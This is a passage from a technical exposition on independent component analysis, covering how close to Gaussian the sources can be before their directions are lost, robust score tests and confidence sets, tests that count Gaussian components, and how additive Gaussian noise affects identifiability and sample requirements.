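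The method also learns from mixtures, which are closer to Gaussian than the sources. Along a random direction in $d$ dimensions, equal sources keep on average a fraction $3/(d+2)$ of their excess kurtosis, which is 30% for 8 dimensions and 0.4% for 768. EFICA avoids this loss by estimating its functions from sources it has already separated, but the first separation must be good enough for those estimates to be useful.

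## Deciding whether the sources are far enough from Gaussian

The Cramér–Rao bound assumes the shape of each source's distribution is known, but in practice the analyst must judge from the data whether the sources are non-Gaussian enough for the sample size. In *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014) studied this question by letting the sources approach the Gaussian as the sample grew, and found a threshold.

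### A threshold at 1/√n

Sokol and colleagues model each source as drawn from a Gaussian with probability $1-b$ and from another fixed distribution, the contaminant, with probability $b$. Comon's theorem applies for any fixed $b$ above zero, but they let $b$ shrink as $n$ grows, for instance as $b = n^{-\rho}$. They then compare the true mixing matrix $A$ with a wrong matrix $B$ that gives the same covariance, $AA^{\top} = BB^{\top}$.

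Purely Gaussian sources would produce the same data distribution under both matrices, $A$ and $B$. The distributions can differ only because of samples in which at least one source took a contaminated value, and with $d$ sources these make up a fraction of about $db$. The distribution functions under $A$ and $B$ therefore differ by an amount proportional to $b$. Sokol and colleagues measure this difference by the uniform distance, which is the largest gap between two distribution functions at any point. For small $b$, the uniform distance between the data distributions is at most about $4db$ times that between the contaminant and the Gaussian.

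The analyst sees only the empirical distribution function, which gives, for each point, the fraction of samples that lie below it in every coordinate. Its sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the ratio of gap to error is of order $\sqrt n\,b$. If $b$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, this ratio goes to zero, and in the limit the empirical function is equally close to the predictions from $A$ and $B$. If $b$ falls more slowly and the leading terms of the two distributions differ, the gap eventually exceeds any multiple of the sampling error.

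Sokol and colleagues checked this with two sources and an exponential contaminant. (Their theorems assume the contaminant has mean zero, which is true of a standard exponential only after subtracting 1.) In one of their two matrices the first variable influences the second, and in the other the second influences the first. In whitened coordinates the matrices differ by a rotation of about 24 degrees. For each setting they simulated 1,000 data sets and counted how often the empirical function was further than $1/\sqrt n$ from the prediction of the wrong matrix.

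The experiment used $n$ up to 5,000, and $n = 50{,}000$ for a range of exponents. As the theory predicts, the frequency approached 1 at $\rho = 0.25$ but not at $\rho = 0.5$ or $0.75$. The results were unclear between 0.3 and 0.5, which Sokol and colleagues attributed to the sample size. The slow growth of the ratio $\sqrt n\,b = n^{1/2-\rho}$ when $\rho$ is near one half supports this explanation. The ratio is 15 for $\rho = 0.25$ at 50,000 samples, but reaching 15 takes 68 million samples with $\rho = 0.35$ and about 560 billion with $\rho = 0.4$. To save time, they also searched for the largest gap over only some of the points, which biases the frequencies downwards. The results are consistent with a threshold at one half, but the experiment could hardly have located one.

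### Rare values that are very large

Sokol and colleagues say that their results "suggest" that nothing beyond $AA^{\top}$ can be recovered below the threshold. The results don't prove this, because the theorem concerns only what can be learned from the empirical distribution function when differences are measured by uniform distance. That distance depends on how many samples lie in a region, and hardly at all on how far out they lie. Sokol and colleagues leave open what the theorem implies for practical algorithms such as FastICA.

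The directions can be easy to find even well below the threshold. One example has two sources, $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $b = n^{-0.75}$, which is about 0.00003, roughly thirty times smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. The Gaussian part has standard deviation 1, and the contaminant is a Gaussian with standard deviation 100. Each source then has about 32 contaminated values, nearly all of them far outside the range of the Gaussian part, whose largest value in a million samples is about 5.

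When source 1 takes the value 100 and source 2 an ordinary value near 1, the sample is almost exactly 100 times the first column of $A$. In a scatter plot, the samples form a round or elliptical cloud with two thin lines of points extending from it, one along each column. A line fitted to the 32 points from one source has an interference of about $1/(32 \times 100^2)$, or three in a million, and an angular error of a tenth of a degree. This is consistent with the Cramér–Rao bound, which is about two in a million for these sources because $J$ is about 1.3.

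The estimate improves further as $n$ grows with the same $b = n^{-0.75}$, because the number of contaminated values, $nb$, also grows. Consistent estimation is therefore possible in a setting where the theorem shows nothing in uniform distance.

Whether the threshold applies to every method depends on the contaminant's tails. If the ratio of the contaminant's density to the Gaussian density has a finite mean square under the Gaussian, as it does for a uniform contaminant, the whole sample becomes statistically indistinguishable from a Gaussian one as $\sqrt n\,b$ goes to zero. No algorithm can then recover $A$. This matches the $3/(n\,k_4^2)$ rule, since $k_4$ is proportional to $b$ for such sources. With much heavier tails, recovery can remain possible until $nb$ itself goes to zero, when the sample probably contains no contaminated values. An exponential contaminant counts as heavy-tailed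 in principle. At $b = n^{-0.75}$, however, a source would produce on average less than one exponential value above the largest Gaussian one, even in a trillion samples, so the threshold is still a fair description of any feasible experiment.

For rare, strong sources, how well ICA can determine a source's direction depends on the number of active samples times their squared size, provided that they stand out clearly from the background. The fraction of samples that are active is therefore a poor guide. Thirty-two samples of size 100 determine the direction as well as 3,200 samples of size 10. If a million samples contain only 32 such large ones, trimming the most extreme 0.01% before running ICA would delete them all. A faulty sensor can also produce 32 strange samples in a million, so the analyst should look at them individually before calling them a source.

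### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

Econometricians met the same difficulty with instrumental variables, where a researcher estimates the effect of a cause using a third variable that shifts the cause. In theory, any non-zero shift is enough to identify the effect, but a small shift gives confidence intervals that miss the true effect far too often. Econometricians call this weak identification and study it by letting the shift shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows, the same rate at which Sokol and colleagues found their threshold.

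An ordinary 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the log-likelihood having one clear peak, shaped like a parabola, near the true angle. For nearly Gaussian sources, the expected log-likelihood is almost flat in the rotation angle, so random variation in the sample determines where the actual log-likelihood peaks. The standard error is calculated from the same sample at that peak, and can be much too small.

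Lee and Mesters (2023), in *Locally Robust Inference for Non-Gaussian Linear Simultaneous Equations Models*, show how severe this problem is even in a very simple case, with two whitened sources, one unknown angle, and a source density that the analyst knows exactly. The sources follow a Student's t distribution, which approaches the Gaussian as its degrees of freedom increase. In 5,000 simulated samples per setting, they counted how often a Wald test, the test behind the ordinary interval, rejected the true angle. The test should reject it 5% of the time.

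The table adds the standard error of the angle according to the Cramér–Rao bound, calculated from $J = \nu(\nu+1)/((\nu-2)(\nu+3))$ for $\nu$ degrees of freedom.

| Degrees of freedom | Samples | Standard error of the angle | True angle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 250 | 16.0° | 25.3% |
| 15 | 500 | 11.3° | 21.8% |
| 10 | 250 | 10.7° | 20.6% |
| 15 | 750 | 9.2° | 17.1% |
| 10 | 500 | 7.5° | 13.1% |
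| 10 | 750 | 6.2° | 9.9% |
| 5 | 250 | 5.1° | 8.9% |
| 5 | 500 | 3.6° | 6.4% |
| 5 | 750 | 3.0° | 6.1% |

The rejection rate follows the standard error closely, whichever combination of shape and sample size produced it. In this setting, ordinary intervals are tolerable when the theoretical error is below about 4 degrees and badly misleading when it is above 10. They are therefore least reliable when the direction is uncertain, which is when an analyst needs them most. There is no reason to expect these limits to be looser when the density is unknown or there are more than two sources.

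### Tests that remain valid near the Gaussian

The cure is to stop estimating the angle. In the same simulations, a score test rejected the true angle between 4.2% and 5.3% of the time in every setting. It takes a candidate angle $\alpha$, rotates the data back by that angle to get two candidate sources $y_1$ and $y_2$, and computes

$$T(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\psi(y_{1i})\,y_{2i} - \psi(y_{2i})\,y_{1i}\big],$$

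where $\psi$ is the score function of the sources. At the true angle the candidates are independent with mean zero, so each term averages zero and has variance $2(J-1)$. The test rejects the candidate when $T^2$ is too large for that variance. No step requires a well-determined angle.

Repeating the test over a grid of angles and keeping those it does not reject gives a confidence set. For nearly Gaussian sources, $\psi(y)$ is close to $y$, so the two products nearly cancel at every angle, not just the true one. The test then keeps most of the grid, and the set is correctly very wide because the data barely constrain the angle.

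With unknown densities the construction needs more care. Lee and Mesters proceed as follows:

1. Fix a candidate value for the parameters that may be poorly identified, estimate the well-identified ones (such as means and scales) in the usual way, and compute the candidate sources.
2. Estimate the score function of each candidate source by regression on a handful of smooth curves, called B-splines.
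3. Subtract from the test statistic the part that small changes in the densities, means or scales could explain. Small errors in estimating these then have no first-order effect on the result.
4. Divide by the estimated variance, leaving out any direction in which the information is zero, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are directions left.

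Step 4 matters because two Gaussian sources make the information matrix singular, as they did for the Cramér–Rao bound. *Locally Regular and Efficient Tests in Non-Regular Semiparametric Models* (Lee, 2024) gives the general theory. When the information about a parameter is zero, no estimator of it can have the same limiting behaviour at the true distribution and at distributions too close to tell apart from it, but tests built with the subtraction in step 3 can.

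The guarantee is local, covering source densities of the form $\eta(1 + h/\sqrt n)$ with $h$ bounded. It therefore includes contamination at Sokol and colleagues' threshold if the contaminant's density is at most a fixed multiple of the Gaussian's. It does not cover the counter-case, where rare, enormous values put the density outside that neighbourhood. Lee and Mesters say that they have not proved control over all densities at once, and that it is an open question whether anyone can do so without unreasonable restrictions.

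### Simulated coverage

*Locally robust inference for non-Gaussian SVAR models* (Hoesch, Lee and Mesters, 2024) extends the test to structural vector autoregressions, which are standard in macroeconomics. In these models, several series depend on their own past and on independent current shocks. Subtracting the effect of the past leaves an ICA problem with the shocks as sources.

They compared their test with two by Thorsten Drautzburg and Jonathan Wright, from *Refining set-identification in VARs through independence* (2023), which also fix the candidate value in advance. One tests whether particular third- and fourth-order cross-moments of the candidate shocks are zero. It does not require full independence, but using fourth-order conditions requires eight finite moments. The other tests for any dependence at all. Both get their critical values from a bootstrap, which uses many artificial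 samples.

The table shows how often a nominal 95% confidence set would contain the true value, for two series, one lag and 500 observations. Each figure is 100% minus the rejection rate that Hoesch and colleagues report from 1,000 simulations.

| Method | Gaussian | t, 10 degrees | t, 5 degrees | Sharp central peak | Two separate peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust score test, least-squares inputs | 94.7 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 96.3 |
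| Robust score test, refined inputs | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Drautzburg–Wright, moments | 96.1 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 97.1 |
| Drautzburg–Wright, independence | 96.2 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 71.5 | 94.5 |
| Ordinary interval, t likelihood | 83.3 | 88.7 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary interval, moments | 67.0 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 85.5 | 94.7 |

The ordinary intervals fail in different cases. The moment-based interval is worst for near-Gaussian sources, because identification is weak there. The t-likelihood interval also fails for sources with two peaks, because a t density is the wrong shape for light-tailed sources. A likelihood ratio test with the same density rejected the true parameter value in all of those simulations. Hoesch and colleagues attribute the single bad result for the Drautzburg–Wright tests, 71.5%, to slow convergence rather than weak identification.

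Coverage alone is a poor reason to choose a test, because a confidence set containing every angle has perfect coverage but rules out nothing. Among the tests that kept to their nominal level, the score test usually rejected wrong values most often. Both Drautzburg–Wright tests had very little power when the sources followed t distributions.

Two applications show what difference this makes, because the ordinary intervals alone could not have shown which one had the more informative shocks. For US wages and employment from 1970 to 2014, an earlier analysis using non-Gaussianity reported narrow intervals around a demand elasticity of −0.317 and a supply elasticity of 0.514. The robust 95% set contains this pair of estimates but is far wider. For mild demand elasticities, it includes almost any supply elasticity on the grid, which ran up to 3. For the world oil market, the shocks were more informative,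 and the robust set kept the price elasticity of supply below 0.04 on a grid that ran up to 0.1.

The method does not scale well. With three series, twelve lags and 200 observations, confidence sets from the version with least-squares inputs contained the true value only 79% to 84% of the time for Gaussian and t-distributed shocks. The oil model, with just three unknown parameters, required a grid of 500,000 points. A full confidence set for 768 sources would require searching over 294,528 angles. Testing a single candidate rotation takes comparatively little computation, but for large problems the analyst needs to ask a coarser question, such as how many sources are Gaussian.

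### Counting the Gaussian components

Testing each measured series for normality, as many applied studies do, is a nearly useless check of the non-Gaussianity condition. If two Gaussian sources and one Laplace source are mixed with equal weights, each measurement has an excess kurtosis of 0.33. With 10,000 samples, that is almost seven standard errors from zero, so every measurement fails the normality test even though the two Gaussian sources cannot be separated. Rejecting joint normality shows only that at least one source is non-Gaussian.

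Radojicic and Nordhausen (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, use a matrix of fourth moments to estimate how many sources are non-Gaussian. After whitening, they weight each sample by its squared length $r^2$ and compute $\mathbb{E}[r^2xx^{\top}]/(d+2)$. If the sources are independent, the eigenvalues of this matrix are $1 + k_4(s_j)/(d+2)$, so each Gaussian source contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1. They use a bootstrap test to check whether a given number of eigenvalues are equal, and repeat it for different numbers to get the estimate. A matrix less sensitive to outliers can be used instead, but a Gaussian source's eigenvalue may then depend on the other sources and be hard to recognise in a finite sample.

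*Robust Estimation of the non-Gaussian Dimension in Structural Linear Models* (Cabello, 2023) surveys other procedures from econometrics. Alain Guay's method arranges the fourth-order cumulants of the data in a matrix. In the ICA model this matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per source, each multiplied by the source's excess kurtosis, so its rank equals the number of sources with non-zero excess kurtosis. The analyst can estimate that rank without fitting ICA. Cabello extends the idea to time series in which the shocks may enter with unknown leads and lags, but this requires assuming eight finite moments. Fourth moments alone miss sources with zero excess kurtosis, but Cabello's method can also use third-order information, which detects such sources if they are skewed.

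An alternative is to run ICA and test each recovered source for normality, as some econometricians do. This can work for a few series, but the test is biased if it uses the same samples as the fit. FastICA chooses directions along which those samples look non-Gaussian, so a recovered source will look more non-Gaussian than a fixed direction would, and the usual critical values are too lenient. Testing on held-out samples removes this bias.

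Passing a normality test is also a much lower bar than having a usable direction. Suppose the sample excess kurtosis of a source lies $z$ standard errors from zero. For near-Gaussian data the standard error is $\sqrt{24/n}$, and putting $k_4 = z\sqrt{24/n}$ into the near-Gaussian limit for two similar symmetric sources gives

$$\text{interference per pair} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{8z^2}.$$

At $z = 2$, where a test just rejects normality, the interference from one other source is 3%, which corresponds to an angular error of 10 degrees. Reducing this interference to 1% requires $z = 3.5$, and keeping the total from 767 similar sources to 1% requires a $z$ of about 98. In high dimensions, a small p-value in a normality test is therefore weak evidence that the sources can be separated accurately, and analysts would do better to report $z$.

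### A bootstrap diagnostic and the risk of pre-testing

Junare (2026), in *Two Gaussians, Too Many*, directly tests the condition of Comon's theorem. The null hypothesis is that at most one source is Gaussian. The method fits the mixing matrix by maximum likelihood, assuming a flexible family of densities that includes the Gaussian as a limiting case. It then refits the model to many bootstrap samples and tests whether the estimates are normally distributed. If the directions are identified, the bootstrap estimates follow a normal distribution in large samples. If two sources are Gaussian, the estimates of their columns are scattered and their distribution has two peaks, so non-normality suggests that the condition fails.

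The number of bootstrap replications has to grow more slowly than the sample size, because a normality test with enough replications will detect the small departures from normality that any finite sample produces. In simulations with three sources, the diagnostic rejected at close to the nominal rate when at most one source was Gaussian, and its power against a second Gaussian source rose with the sample size. The number of replications controlled the trade-off between false alarms and power. The diagnostic could also show which columns of the mixing matrix were affected when applied to one entry at a time, but only in large samples. The usual normality test on the measured series could not distinguish the good cases from the bad ones. When one source was Gaussian and another nearly so, that test rejected less often as the sample grew, while the diagnostic rejected more often.

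If a test's null hypothesis is that the sources are far enough from Gaussian, failure to reject it in a small sample is only weak evidence that they are. The eigenvalue tests instead assume that a given number of components are Gaussian, and they count a component as non-Gaussian only when the data provide evidence against that assumption. This makes them safer for deciding whether to trust a direction.

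Any such test creates a further problem if the analyst reports ordinary intervals only when the data pass. When the sources are nearly Gaussian, the samples that pass are disproportionately those that look structured by chance, and the same chance structure shifts the estimated directions. Intervals reported only after a pass can therefore cover the truth less often than intervals reported for every sample. Junare shows that the bootstrap diagnostic avoids this problem in the limit, because under the null its distribution given the data no longer depends on the data. But that argument assumes strong identification, which is in doubt when the sources are close to Gaussian. The robust score test needs no preliminary check, because its confidence set widens as the information decreases.

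### What to report when several components fail

When several components look Gaussian, the analyst loses only the individual directions within that group. Radojicic and Nordhausen write the data as

$$x = A_1 s + A_2 g,$$

where $s$ holds the non-Gaussian sources and $g$ the Gaussian ones. Of $A_2$, only the subspace that its columns span is identifiable, together with the product $A_2A_2^{\top}$. If the variables in $s$ depend on one another, $A_1$ too is only identifiable as a subspace.

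The subspace of the Gaussian sources can be estimated very accurately even though the directions inside it are arbitrary. With six Laplace sources, four Gaussian sources and 10,000 samples, the limit on the interference between a Laplace source and a Gaussian one is 0.0001 one way and 0.0002 the other, so the two groups can be separated accurately. But any four perpendicular directions within the whitened Gaussian group fit the data equally well.

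Some useful quantities do not depend on that choice. The Gaussian group contributes covariance $A_2A_2^{\top} = \Sigma - A_1A_1^{\top}$ to the measurements, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data, and the diagonal of this matrix gives the variance the group contributes to each measurement. The squared length of $g$ in each sample is also well defined, so an analyst can still find samples in which the group as a whole is unusually active. The data do not justify naming, ranking or plotting single directions within the group.

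Real sources seldom divide neatly into Gaussian and non-Gaussian, and the 5% level of a normality test is an arbitrary cutoff. It makes more sense to group sources by their pairwise error. Two sources belong in the same group if the limit on their mutual interference exceeds the application's tolerance, and in different groups otherwise. This rule correctly gives a nearly Gaussian source its own direction when no other source is nearly Gaussian. The grouping also depends on the sample size $n$, so a block of four components at 10,000 samples may split into single directions at a million.

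## What Gaussian noise changes

All the calculations so far assume that the measurements contain nothing except the mixed sources. Real measurements also contain noise, and the usual model for it is

$$x = As + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian and independent of the sources, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that the analyst does not know. The noise may be stronger in some measurements than in others, and correlated between them.

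Without noise, knowing $A$ is enough to recover the sources, because $s = A^{-1}x$. With noise, even the exact $A$ gives only $A^{-1}x = s + A^{-1}\eta$, so identifying $A$ and recovering the sources become separate problems. If the noise is Gaussian, the data still determine the directions of the columns of $A$, but not the source values.

### Where a source ends and the noise begins

Suppose a source has a Gaussian part, so that $s_1 = y + g$, where $g$ is Gaussian and independent of $y$. The source adds $a_1y + a_1g$ to the measurements, where $a_1$ is the first column of $A$. The data have the same distribution whether we treat $a_1g$ as part of the source's contribution or as noise.

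Forré (2026) calls a variable Gaussian-free if no independent Gaussian of positive variance can be split off from it. Forré proves that every variable is the sum of a Gaussian-free part and an independent Gaussian part (possibly zero), and that this split is unique apart from a constant shift.

The characteristic function $\varphi(t) = \mathbb{E}\,e^{itX}$ determines how large the Gaussian part of $X$ is. Adding an independent zero-mean Gaussian of variance $v$ multiplies $\varphi$ by $e^{-vt^2/2}$, so removing one multiplies it by $e^{vt^2/2}$. The removal is valid as long as the result is still a characteristic function. Characteristic functions never exceed 1 in absolute value, which limits $v$, and the largest valid $v$ is the variance of the Gaussian part.

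For example, take an equal mixture of two Gaussians of variance 1, centred at −1 and 1. Its characteristic function is $\cos t\; e^{-t^2/2}$. Removing a Gaussian of variance 1 leaves $\cos t$, the characteristic function of a coin flip between −1 and 1. Removing any more would leave an unbounded function, which no characteristic function can be. Half of this source's variance of 2 is therefore indistinguishable from Gaussian noise.

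The earlier source, a standard Gaussian with rare, enormous values, is another example. Its Gaussian-free part is exactly zero almost all the time, so we cannot tell from the data whether the source is always active or is zero between the enormous values.

Many textbook sources are Gaussian-free. Any variable whose values do not cover the whole line, such as a uniform, exponential or two-valued one, is Gaussian-free. Laplace and Student's t variables are too, because their characteristic functions decay more slowly than any Gaussian's.

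The table shows what the exact distribution of $x$ determines, up to order and sign, when $A$ has linearly independent columns and every source has variance 1.

| Quantity | Sources non-Gaussian | Sources Gaussian-free |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the columns of $A$ | yes | yes |
| Lengths of the columns | no | yes |
| Distributions of the sources | only up to added Gaussian noise | yes |
| Noise covariance $\Sigma$ | no | yes |
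| Value of each source in each sample | no | no |

The directions can still be identified because shifting a Gaussian part between source 1 and the noise changes only how much Gaussian variation lies along $a_1$. The non-Gaussian part stays on the same line. But Comon's allowance for one Gaussian source no longer applies, because a Gaussian source now counts as part of the noise.

Koldovský and Tichavský (2007), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Bias of FastICA-based Algorithms in Presence of Additive Noise*, cite a proof by Davies that $A$ and the noise covariance are not jointly identifiable, and conclude that it makes no sense to estimate both. Forré's results show that, for general non-Gaussian sources, this ambiguity affects $\Sigma$ and the lengths of the columns of $A$, but not their directions.

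An analyst can always assume that the sources have no Gaussian part by counting any Gaussian part as noise. This settles how to describe the data, but the analyst still doesn't know what produced them. For example, if 99% of a source's variance is Gaussian and 1% is Laplace, the analyst would describe it as a small Laplace source and count the other 99% as noise.

### Why fourth cumulants ignore the noise

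An algorithm needs a quantity that depends on $A$ but not on $\Sigma$. The fourth cumulant of a projection $u^{\top}x$ is one:

1. The projection is $\sum_j (u^{\top}a_j)s_j + u^{\top}\eta$, a sum of independent variables, so the fourth cumulants of its terms add.
2. By the $w^4$ scaling rule, source $j$ contributes $(u^{\top}a_j)^4\,k_4(s_j)$.
3. The noise term $u^{\top}\eta$ is Gaussian, so it contributes zero whatever its variance.

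The result is

$$\kappa_4(u^{\top}x) = \sum_j (u^{\top}a_j)^4\,k_4(s_j).$$

Here $\kappa_4$ is $\mathbb{E}[X^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]^2$ for a variable with mean zero. Excess kurtosis divides this quantity by the squared variance, so it falls when noise raises the variance. Noise also changes the plain fourth moment, $\mathbb{E}[X^4]$.

The same cancellation applies to every cumulant above the second. *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (2013) relies on it even when there are more sources than dimensions. A contrast function such as tanh has no exact cancellation of this kind.

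### Whitening with the wrong covariance

Most ICA algorithms first whiten the data using its covariance, the second cumulant. This covariance is $AA^{\top} + \Sigma$, which includes the noise covariance $\Sigma$. After whitening, the signal and noise together have identity covariance, but the columns of the whitened mixing matrix are generally no longer perpendicular.

If two columns of the mixing matrix have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, and each measurement has independent noise of variance 1, the columns are 73.4 degrees apart after whitening. An algorithm that requires perpendicular directions must be wrong by 8.3 degrees on average, however many samples it has. With a noise variance of 0.1, the angle is 86.6 degrees and the average error is 1.7 degrees.

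Whitening still works if $\Sigma = ADA^{\top}$ for some diagonal matrix $D$. The noise is then equivalent to independent noise added to each source before mixing, so the model is ordinary ICA with noisier sources. Noise of equal strength in all measurements has this form when the columns of $A$ are perpendicular.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Provable ICA with Unknown Gaussian Noise*, replaced the covariance with a matrix built from fourth cumulants. The second derivatives of $\kappa_4(u^{\top}x)$ with respect to $u$ form the matrix

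$$H(u) = 12\sum_j (u^{\top}a_j)^2\,k_4(s_j)\,a_ja_j^{\top} = A\,D(u)\,A^{\top},$$

with $D(u)$ diagonal. It has the same structure as the noise-free covariance, and $\Sigma$ does not appear in it. The method picks a random $u$, estimates $H(u)$, factors it as $\pm BB^{\top}$ and multiplies the data by $B^{-1}$. The columns of $B^{-1}A$ are then perpendicular, although they have different lengths. This step is called quasi-whitening. The directions that make the fourth cumulant a local maximum or minimum are still those of the columns, so a search can find them despite the unequal lengths.

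Errors can build up when the directions are found one after another, with or without noise. Arora and colleagues therefore search the subspace perpendicular to the directions already found only to get a starting point, then search again from that point in the full space. They also recover $\Sigma$ by subtracting the estimate of $AA^{\top}$ from the covariance of the data. They can do this in their main analysis because the sources are known to take the values −1 and 1, which fixes the lengths of $A$'s columns.

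The factorisation requires all the diagonal entries of $D(u)$ to have the same sign, so it fails for a mixture of, say, Laplace and uniform sources. Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2013), in *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise*, remove this restriction by using the cumulants twice. For any symmetric matrix $M$, the joint fourth cumulants of the measurements give the matrix

$$Q(M) = \sum_j k_4(s_j)\,(a_j^{\top}Ma_j)\,a_ja_j^{\top}.$$

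The method first computes $Q(I)$, in which source $j$ has the weight $k_4(s_j)\lVert a_j\rVert^2$. It then computes $Q(M)$ with $M = Q(I)^{-1}$. Since $a_j^{\top}Ma_j = 1/(k_4(s_j)\lVert a_j\rVert^2)$, the kurtosis cancels and source $j$ has the weight $1/\lVert a_j\rVert^2$, which is always positive.

With estimated cumulants, sampling error can still produce a matrix that is not positive definite, which has no such factorisation. Existing software also needs some changes to work on quasi-whitened data. For example, the standard kurtosis update in FastICA subtracts $3w$, which is correct only for data with identity covariance.

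### An iteration that needs no whitening

Voss, Belkin and Rademacher (2015), in *A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA*, avoid the factorisation. They compute a matrix $C = ADA^{\top}$ from fourth cumulants, where the diagonal matrix $D$ may have entries of both signs, and use the product $\langle u,v\rangle_C = u^{\top}C^{-1}v$. This product is zero for any two different columns of $A$, so the columns are perpendicular under it without any transformation of the data. A vector's product with itself can be negative, unlike a squared length in Euclidean geometry, which is why the method is called pseudo-Euclidean gradient iteration (PEGI).

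Each step replaces $u$ by the gradient of $\kappa_4(v^{\top}x)$ at $v = C^{-1}u$, rescaled to length 1. If $u = \sum_j \alpha_ja_j$, the step turns each coefficient into

$$\alpha_j^3\,\frac{k_4(s_j)}{d_j^3}$$

times a common constant, where $d_j$ is the $j$th diagonal entry of $D$. This is the cubing that makes FastICA fast, without the need for perpendicular columns. With exact cumulants, the iteration converges from almost every starting point to the direction of one column. To find the next column, the algorithm subtracts the components along those already found, using the same product to measure them.

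Voss and colleagues tested PEGI on 14 sources with seven different distributions, using 100 simulated data sets for each sample size and noise level. With enough samples, PEGI combined with the recovery formula described below beat FastICA with tanh, JADE and a FastICA variant designed for noisy data. With fewer samples it did worse, because it relies more on accurate fourth-order statistics. PEGI needed fewer samples than the group's earlier method based on quasi-whitening. Two of the 14 sources followed a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose fourth moment is infinite, so the theory does not cover that part of the test.

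### What the sample bounds say

Arora and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows at most polynomially with the dimension, the inverse of the permitted error, the sizes of $A$ and $\Sigma$, and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. They do not work out the exponents. Belkin and colleagues do so for their quasi-whitening step. To make the cosine of the angle between any two transformed columns at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

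$$n = O\!\left(\frac{d^{10}c^{16}}{\epsilon^2\delta}\cdot\frac{k_{\max}^2}{k_{\min}^4}\cdot\Big(\mu_8 + \frac{\sigma_\eta^8}{\sigma_{\min}^8}\Big)\right)$$

samples. In this formula, $c$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $A$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The largest and smallest absolute excess kurtosis are $k_{\max}$ and $k_{\min}$, the largest eighth moment of any source is $\mu_8$, and $\sigma_\eta$ is the standard deviation of the noise in its strongest direction.

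Doubling the dimension multiplies this bound by 1,024. With ten sources, $d^{10}$ alone is ten billion, so the bound is too large to be useful for planning a study. It is an upper bound on what one method needs, and its proof is not optimized for tightness. The bound is infinite for sources without a finite eighth moment.

Some of its exponents are nevertheless realistic. Halving every excess kurtosis quadruples the middle factor, as in the $3/(n\,k_4^2)$ rule. A short calculation also gives the eighth power of the noise level.

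### The dilution rule

Cumulants remove the noise from the quantity being estimated. They do not remove it from the sampling error, which depends on the total variance of the data. Consider a projection of variance 1 in which one source supplies a share $r$ of the variance and Gaussian noise supplies the rest:

$$y = \sqrt{r}\,s + \sqrt{1-r}\,g.$$

The fourth cumulant of the first term is $(\sqrt r)^4k_4 = r^2k_4$, and that of the second is zero. The excess kurtosis of the projection is therefore $r^2k_4$. Inserting this into the near-Gaussian limit for two similar symmetric sources gives

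$$\text{interference per pair} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{3}{n\,r^4k_4^2},$$

so the number of samples needed grows as $1/r^4$.

| Source's share of the variance, $r$ | Excess kurtosis that remains | Samples needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 25% | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 4% | 625 times |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 times |

Without noise, two sources with an excess kurtosis of 0.5 need at least 1,200 samples to reach one per cent interference. If noise makes up half the variance ($r = 1/2$), they need 19,200, and if it makes up nine tenths, they need 12 million. When the noise dominates, $r$ is roughly inversely proportional to the noise variance, so $1/r^4$ grows as the eighth power of the noise's standard deviation, the same power as in the bound of Belkin and colleagues.

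Gaussian noise reduces skewness less than kurtosis. Skewness falls to $r^{3/2}k_3$, so the number of samples needed for skewed near-Gaussian sources grows as $1/r^3$, a factor of 8 at $r = 1/2$.

Under the rule, the whitened columns remain perpendicular, as in the noise-free case. If column 1 tilts towards column 2, column 2 must therefore tilt equally in the opposite direction, and the data provide two independent measurements of this one angle. If $\Sigma$ is completely unknown, the whitened columns need not be perpendicular, so the two tilts are separate unknowns with one measurement each. Repeating the Fisher information calculation with $\Sigma$ unknown doubles the limit to $6/(n\,r^4k_4^2)$ for similar near-Gaussian sources, but leaves the dilution factor unchanged.

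Noise also makes the results depend on the mixing matrix again, which had dropped out of the Cramér–Rao bound. If each measurement has independent noise of variance 0.1 and the two columns of $A$ have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, applying $A^{-1}$ leaves noise of variance 0.13 in each recovered source, so $r$ is 0.88. If the columns are only 10 degrees apart, the noise variance is 3.3 and $r$ is 0.23.

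### Recovering the source values

When the mixtures are noisy, inverting even a perfect estimate of the mixing matrix $A$ can recover the sources less accurately than using an algorithm that ignores the noise. Koldovský and Tichavský (2006), in *Methods of Fair Comparison of Performance of Linear ICA Techniques*, separated two-valued signals from noisy mixtures and counted the wrong values. FastICA and JADE made fewer errors than the exact inverse of $A$.

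The inverse removes all interference from other sources, but it amplifies the noise when columns are close together. Accepting a little interference can reduce the noise by more. The matrix $B$ that minimises the mean squared error of $Bx$ as an estimate of $s$ is the usual regression formula,

$$B = \operatorname{Cov}(s,x)\operatorname{Cov}(x)^{-1} = A^{\top}\operatorname{Cov}(x)^{-1}.$$

It also gives every source the highest possible ratio of source variance to the combined variance of interference and noise. Koldovský and Tichavský recommend this ratio for comparing methods on noisy data. The signal-to-interference ratio excludes noise, so the exact inverse scores highest on it even when the inverse's output is mostly noise.

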